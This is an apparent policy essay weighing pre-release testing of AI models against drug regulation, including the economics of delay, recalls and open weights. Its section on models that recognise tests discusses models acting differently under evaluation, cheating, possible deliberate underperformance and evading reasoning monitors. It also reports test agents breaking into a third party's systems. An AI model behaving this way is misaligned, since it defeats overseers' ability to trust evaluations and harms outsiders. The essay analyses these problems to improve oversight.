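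AI models differ from drugs here only in degree. Frances Kelsey doubted thalidomide's safety in 1960, but drug reviewers did not yet routinely check for birth defects. Reviewers now know what to look for partly because earlier drugs harmed people. AI testers can learn the same way, as OpenAI did when it turned the July break-in into a test. But newer models keep gaining abilities, so a list of their possible harms goes out of date faster than one for drugs.

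Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of treating every imaginable catastrophe as a reason for the strictest response. Someone can always imagine an AI model ending the world, so a regulator that did this could never approve anything. Regulators also need to consider how likely a scenario is and how people would respond.

### Models that recognise tests

In clinical trials, doctors often don't tell patients whether they are getting the real drug, because patients' expectations can affect how they feel. Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

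*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

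Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.2%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.1%. Running a million more tests would not correct this error, because they would have the same flaw. The 3/n rule also fails here, since it assumes the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

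A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding anything, because it might behave exactly as usual. To find out, researchers would have to compare its behaviour when it does and does not recognise the test, which is difficult if it sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, as Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did.

One way to check is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But this method is becoming less dependable, because in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Another way is to examine a model's internal workings, though Carpenter and Ezell note that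 researchers have often tried these methods only on small models.

### Tests that models outgrow

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A test cannot distinguish between two models that both pass nearly all of it, and Cotra had described METR's existing tasks as nearly saturated that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required special safeguards for models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model needed them.

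METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these figures could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate of improvement hardly changed in this analysis. METR's results are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model is above or below a legal limit.

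Longer tasks would help, but preparing them takes a lot of expert time. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, they need 3,200 hours in total. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the organisation may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

Open-ended tasks are harder to design and score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some to its November update. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks may be closer to real research, but different judges may score them differently, so the outcome is less clearly defined than in a test a computer can grade.

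### When the test does the harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking abilities broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was not part of the evaluation, so the test itself harmed a third party.

Drug trials also injure people, but usually people who have agreed to take part. The FDA can block a trial that looks too dangerous, whereas OpenAI did not need the government's permission for its evaluation. The June order covers access to a model before its release, not how its developer tests it.

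A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities could therefore create some of the danger it was meant to prevent, unless it also set rules for containing the tests. But strict containment makes a test less realistic. A model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack a real company, but it may recognise the test more easily, and it may fail at tasks it could complete with internet access.

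### Who runs the tests

Drug and AI companies run or pay for most of the important tests in their fields, and they gain if their products pass. Drug regulators have several ways to limit the effects of this conflict of interest. Because companies need the FDA's permission for human trials, they cannot easily hide that a trial took place. Carpenter and Ezell add that outside scientists and statisticians routinely help design, preregister and analyse trials. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, and it can inspect the company's facilities.

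AI developers have fewer such obligations. Carpenter and Ezell found developers' documentation inconsistent, and some may not record the details of internal tests at all. A company could run ten versions of a test and publish only the most favourable one, and outsiders might never know.

Some companies invite outside testers but set the terms themselves. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, received updated versions 11 days before, and delivered its final report four days before. OpenAI published its own results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day the model came out, so the public could not examine them beforehand.

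METR had unusually good access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did not want the information to help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers could not check its reasoning. A regulator could reduce this problem by reviewing confidential evidence itself, as the FDA does.

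AI companies also decide what a bad result means. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and released the model with stronger safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. A drug company cannot put a product on sale based only on its own judgement.

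### Would a legal requirement improve the tests?

Drug trials improved partly because the FDA needed them. Carpenter and Ezell explain that its standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental methods, and that work at the National Cancer Institute influenced its view of phased trials. A regulator that can refuse approval also gives companies a reason to do more tests, follow its preferred methods and share their data. Compulsory tests of AI models could have the same effect. They would create a steady demand for better methods, and standard reports would let researchers compare results across companies.

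When Congress passed the 1962 law, researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial. The law could require "adequate and well-controlled investigations" because experts broadly agreed on what those were. AI testers have no equally established method for showing that a model will not cause a catastrophe. A legal requirement might lead them to invent one, or it might give official status to tests that do not work.

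Poor tests could be worse than none if people trusted them too much. Developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass, and courts might protect companies whose models passed, as they have protected makers of medical devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. A test written into law in March 2025, when METR introduced its time horizon, would have been nearly useless a year later. Hong and colleagues likewise conclude that policy on biological risks must change as new evidence arrives.

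Congress could regulate AI testing without naming particular tests. The 1962 law set a general standard for drugs and left the details to the FDA. In 1997 Congress amended that standard to allow approval based on one trial plus supporting evidence, but it still let the FDA decide when one trial was enough. A law on AI could require developers to register their main tests in advance, report every result and give qualified outsiders enough access to repeat the tests. These rules would be useful even while nobody knows the right pass mark, because they would make it harder to hide a bad result. Giving a regulator a veto is harder to justify on the same evidence, because the regulator would have to decide how much to trust a clean result from an imperfect test.

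## The cost of delay and of entry for AI models

A government that requires tests before release must also decide how long they should last. More tests may reveal a danger, but they delay a useful product and cost money that small developers may not have. Economists have studied this trade-off for drugs and, more recently, for AI. Their answers depend mainly on whether anyone can discover the harm before people use the product and whether a release can be undone.

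### When to stop testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) treats approval as a choice that comes up again after every test. The decision depends on q, the probability that the product is good given the results so far. Another test costs c and moves q up or down. The best policy is to release the product once q rises to an upper threshold S, abandon it once q falls to a lower threshold s, and keep testing in between.

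A company and a regulator prefer different thresholds. In this theory the company pays for the tests and earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it tests only to persuade the regulator. The regulator cares whether the product is good but doesn't pay for the tests.

Suppose a good product is worth $100 million to the public, a bad one costs the public $300 million, and the company earns $60 million from either. A regulator that cared only about the public and had to decide immediately would approve the product if

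100q > 300(1 − q), or q > 75%

If the regulator also counted the company's profit, it would approve the product when q is above 60%. The company would like to sell the product at any q. When the regulator can only approve or reject, the company stops testing as soon as q reaches 75%. A regulator that can keep asking for more tests will wait for a higher q, because it loses only time by doing so.

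A stricter standard can lead a company to abandon more good products. If q starts at 50% and the company gives up at 30%, its chance of approval is 44% when the standard is 75%, but only 33% when the standard is 90%. Those worse odds make the company give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani therefore find that a regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would insist on case by case. They suggest that the FDA became able to commit this way after 1962, whereas under the 1938 law it could only keep asking for more evidence.

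If tests were free and delay did no harm, a regulator that set its standard in advance would make no mistakes. When tests are expensive enough or delay does enough harm, society does better if the company decides when to stop testing and makes a single request for approval. Even then, somebody who would bear the harm has to agree, such as a patient or a doctor who can refuse the drug. A month is a long time in AI, which seems to favour light rules, but the victim of a cyberattack has no chance to refuse the AI model that helped the attacker. The argument for leaving the decision to the company is therefore much weaker when the harm falls on third parties.

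### Can withdrawal and lawsuits replace approval?

Henry and Ottaviani assume that a release is final. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a third threshold, z, at which bad news after release causes the product to be withdrawn. They compare prior approval with liability, under which the company pays for the harm its product does.

Whether liability or prior approval works better depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures the whole benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough, because it then has the same gains and losses as society and will test, release and withdraw the product as society would want. If most of the benefit goes to others, the same liability would lead the company to abandon products worth having, so prior approval with fairly lenient standards and no liability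 is better. Henry and colleagues think this helps explain why governments rely mostly on approval for drugs and on lawsuits for ordinary consumer products, with aircraft in between.

An AI model may benefit its users far more than its developer, which would favour requiring approval over relying on liability. Liability also works badly when the possible damage exceeds what the developer owns. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds that developers may honestly believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks they are. Suppose an AI model could cause a $10 billion disaster. A developer who puts the chance at 0.1% expects to pay $10 million in damages and will release the model for a profit of $50 million. If the regulator is right that the chance is 2%, the expected damage is $200 million.

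Rules that apply only after release can also discourage companies from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) considers a company that divides limited resources between building a product and investigating its dangers. If the regulator fines the company for a product with known harms but lets it keep selling one with unknown harms, the company is better off not knowing about the harms. Even without fines, safety research competes with product development for resources. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI team working on long-term risks, which was supposed to get 20% of the company's computing resources but did not.

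### Learning by waiting or by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption. They imagine a technology that raises growth throughout the economy but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that already use it won't be able to stop. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely. The best policy in this case is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, and let others follow as confidence grows.

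In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, it would be best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

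This argument does not support a 30-day wait because, at the rate of learning in the example, 30 days without a disaster would lower the estimated probability of one only from 20% to 19.9%. A short review is useful only if we learn much more from its tests than from waiting.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans assumes instead that harm shows up only in use, and that wider use reveals it sooner. Under that assumption, delaying adoption postpones the benefits without helping society learn about the harms.

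Suppose that, if everyone uses a new AI model, it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If the model is harmful, it also does damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. With lab learning, researchers have a 50% chance of finding the danger during the first period. With learning by use, the chance equals the share of the public that has access, so the danger is certain to be found if everyone has access. The table shows the share that should get access in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's paper.

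| Can the release be undone? | How people learn | 20% chance that the model is harmful | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | By use | Everyone | Everyone |
| Yes | In the lab | Everyone | Nobody |
| No | By use | 69% | Nobody |
| No | In the lab | Nobody | Nobody |

The top right result is the most surprising. With a 30% chance of harm, giving everyone access brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But the 70% chance that the model proves safe and brings its benefit in the second period too is worth 0.63 in advance, which outweighs that loss. Releasing the model is therefore a good experiment if society can stop it. If the release can't be undone, people learn whether the model is harmful too late to help those already affected.

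Neither assumption fits every danger from AI. Before any outsider uses a model, testers can check whether it finds flaws in software. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, notes that the harm from misinformation and disruption to education is hard to assess without real use. A 30-day review of hacking ability could therefore be worthwhile even if a much longer wait to learn how a model affects schools would not be.

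Releasing a model to a limited group is a compromise between delaying it and releasing it to everyone. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of a pause. Guerreiro and colleagues want regulators to be able to require a limited trial when the risk is very uncertain, then use the results to approve the model or withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example.

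They assume that a small trial reveals a lot for its size. In one version of their formula, a trial with 1% of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 10% chance of giving one, and a trial with 25% of them has a 50% chance. Expected harm, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of users. But a trial with carefully chosen partners is better at revealing accidents than misuse, because the partners are unlikely to be criminals.

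### Thirty days for an AI model, ten months for a drug

The FDA aims to review an ordinary drug in ten months. Suppose a company then sells the drug without competition for 12 years. The patent runs during the review, so instant approval would have given the company 12 years and ten months.

AI models become outdated much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, an average interval of 66 days. A model's lead could last more or less time than that, depending on how quickly rivals release theirs.

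| Product | Time in the lead without a review | Length of review | Share of that time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 154 months | 10 months | 6% |
| AI model that leads for four months | 120 days | 30 days | 25% |
| AI model that leads until its developer's next release | 66 days | 30 days | 45% |

A 30-day review can therefore take up a much larger share of a product's best months than a ten-month drug review does. But the figures for AI hold only if the next model still arrives on its original date. If every leading model has to wait 30 days, the next one also arrives 30 days later, so each keeps its lead for as long as before and its developer loses mainly by earning the money a month later. A delay hurts a developer most when its rivals don't face it, as when the government suspended Fable. Delaying every company equally doesn't help drug companies in the same way, because each patent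 expires on its own date whether or not rivals have to wait.

Society's loss from a delay also differs from the developer's. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $300 million in profit over 30 days, $240 million of it at rivals' expense. Customers would gain another $100 million because the model is better than the old ones. A 30-day delay would cost the developer $300 million and customers $100 million, but rivals would keep their $240 million, so society would lose $160 million. With a drug, society may lose far more than the company, because a sick patient may have no good substitute.

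A review has to prevent enough harm to justify this loss. If there is a 1% chance of a hidden danger and the review would find it half the time, the delay is worthwhile only if the danger would do more than about $32 billion of damage before anyone could stop it. At a 5% chance, the threshold is about $6 billion.

The delays don't add up from one model to the next, as long as developers can keep working during a review. If a company releases six models a year and each waits 30 days, the public stays 30 days behind rather than falling six months behind by the end of the year. But if the review keeps the company's own researchers from using the new model, it could also slow the development of the next one.

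### What a recall can undo

How much damage a dangerous AI model does before anyone stops it depends partly on how people access it. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day, as the suspension of Fable showed, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

Even a fast recall does little good if nobody notices the harm. Suppose criminals use an AI model to steal $10 million a day, and it takes 60 days for anyone to trace the thefts to the model. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off the next day, the total loss is $610 million. If the weights are public and banks need another year to improve their defences, the loss is $4.25 billion. Better monitoring that traced the thefts in ten days would reduce the loss to $110 million for the hosted model, but only to $3.75 billion for the public weights.

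A recall also can't undo all the harm a model has done. Switching off a model doesn't make stolen medical records private again, or destroy a virus that someone made with its help. Harm may be hard to reverse even without misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models after discovering that the models harm learning. Being able to withdraw a model therefore protects well against frequent, small harms, but much less well against a catastrophe that could follow from a single use.

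This is a reason to demand more evidence before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model than before it offers the model as a hosted service. The government's 2026 framework appears to do the reverse, since it leaves out open-weight models. As a compromise, a developer could offer the hosted service first and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears. The hosted period would reveal accidents and common kinds of misuse while the developer could still stop them. But it would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, because removing them is much easier with access to the weights.

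Recalls also cost money for businesses that build products on an AI model, and businesses that expect a recall may be reluctant to build on the model at all. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision, given that the harm shows up only after release and undoing the release is expensive. A government could offer AI developers a limited version of this promise. For example, it could agree not to suspend a model over a weakness that reviewers had already examined and accepted, but keep the power to act on new evidence.

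### Would testing protect the largest developers?

Many tests cost about the same whether the developer is large or small. If a model's required tests cost $10 million, they add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $50 million one. They triple the cost for a company that spends $5 million adapting somebody else's model. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a fixed testing cost would leave some products neither tested nor released. This is a reasonable worry, because Thomas found that drug rules hurt small companies most.

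The price of testing is less of a barrier for the most expensive models. A company that can raise $1 billion for training can probably raise another $10 million for tests, and the price of training already keeps most companies out. Delay could be a bigger problem, because an established developer can sell its previous model during a review, while a new company may have nothing to sell and still has to pay its staff.

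A law could exempt developers below a certain annual revenue, such as $500 million. A $10 million test would cost a company just above that line 2% of its revenue. The exemption would protect most small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company may release a very capable model before it has earned anything, and a developer that gives away its weights may never earn much from them. A revenue threshold could therefore exempt some of the releases that are hardest to reverse.

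A better rule would base the requirement on what the AI model can do. The government could run a short, cheap test at public expense and require the full set of tests only for models that score above a limit. If the short test cost $100,000, testing 50 models a year would cost taxpayers $5 million, and the developers of harmless models would pay nothing. But this works only if the short test catches most of the dangerous models, which is difficult when models' abilities change quickly.

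Keeping small developers out could also mean that fewer people look for dangers. In Figueroa and colleagues' theory, companies competing for a market each do less research on harm than a monopolist would, because that research slows them down, but together they can still do more. For example, if a monopolist has a 20% chance of finding a danger and each of three competitors has a 10% chance, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three finds it. Figueroa and colleagues find that competition is more likely to increase total research on harm when luck largely decides who wins the market. When the winner is more predictable, competition pushes companies harder to neglect this research, and the total falls.

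### Defence, medicine and staged access

Delay also holds back people who would use AI to prevent harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems, and one that is better at biology may help researchers develop a treatment. If a new model would let a laboratory get 20% more done each day, the laboratory loses the equivalent of six days' work when the model is delayed by 30 days.

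Staged access can avoid much of this loss. Suppose a new AI model would prevent $100 million of damage from cyberattacks in a month, $70 million of it at 50 large organizations. If those 50 get early access, the loss from a one-month delay falls from $100 million to $30 million. The delay may even be useful because it gives defenders a head start, which is the aim of the June 2026 order.

The main weakness of staged access is that somebody has to choose the partners. The first group for GPT-5.6 had only 20, and it is easy to overlook a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Medical benefits are also harder to preserve than defensive ones. A few research laboratories can get early access, but a patient who wants a better answer about a symptom has to wait for the public release. Other developers can also shorten the defenders' head start. If a rival publishes the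 weights of an equally capable model after two weeks, attackers can use that model while any partner that needed a month to repair its systems is still exposed.
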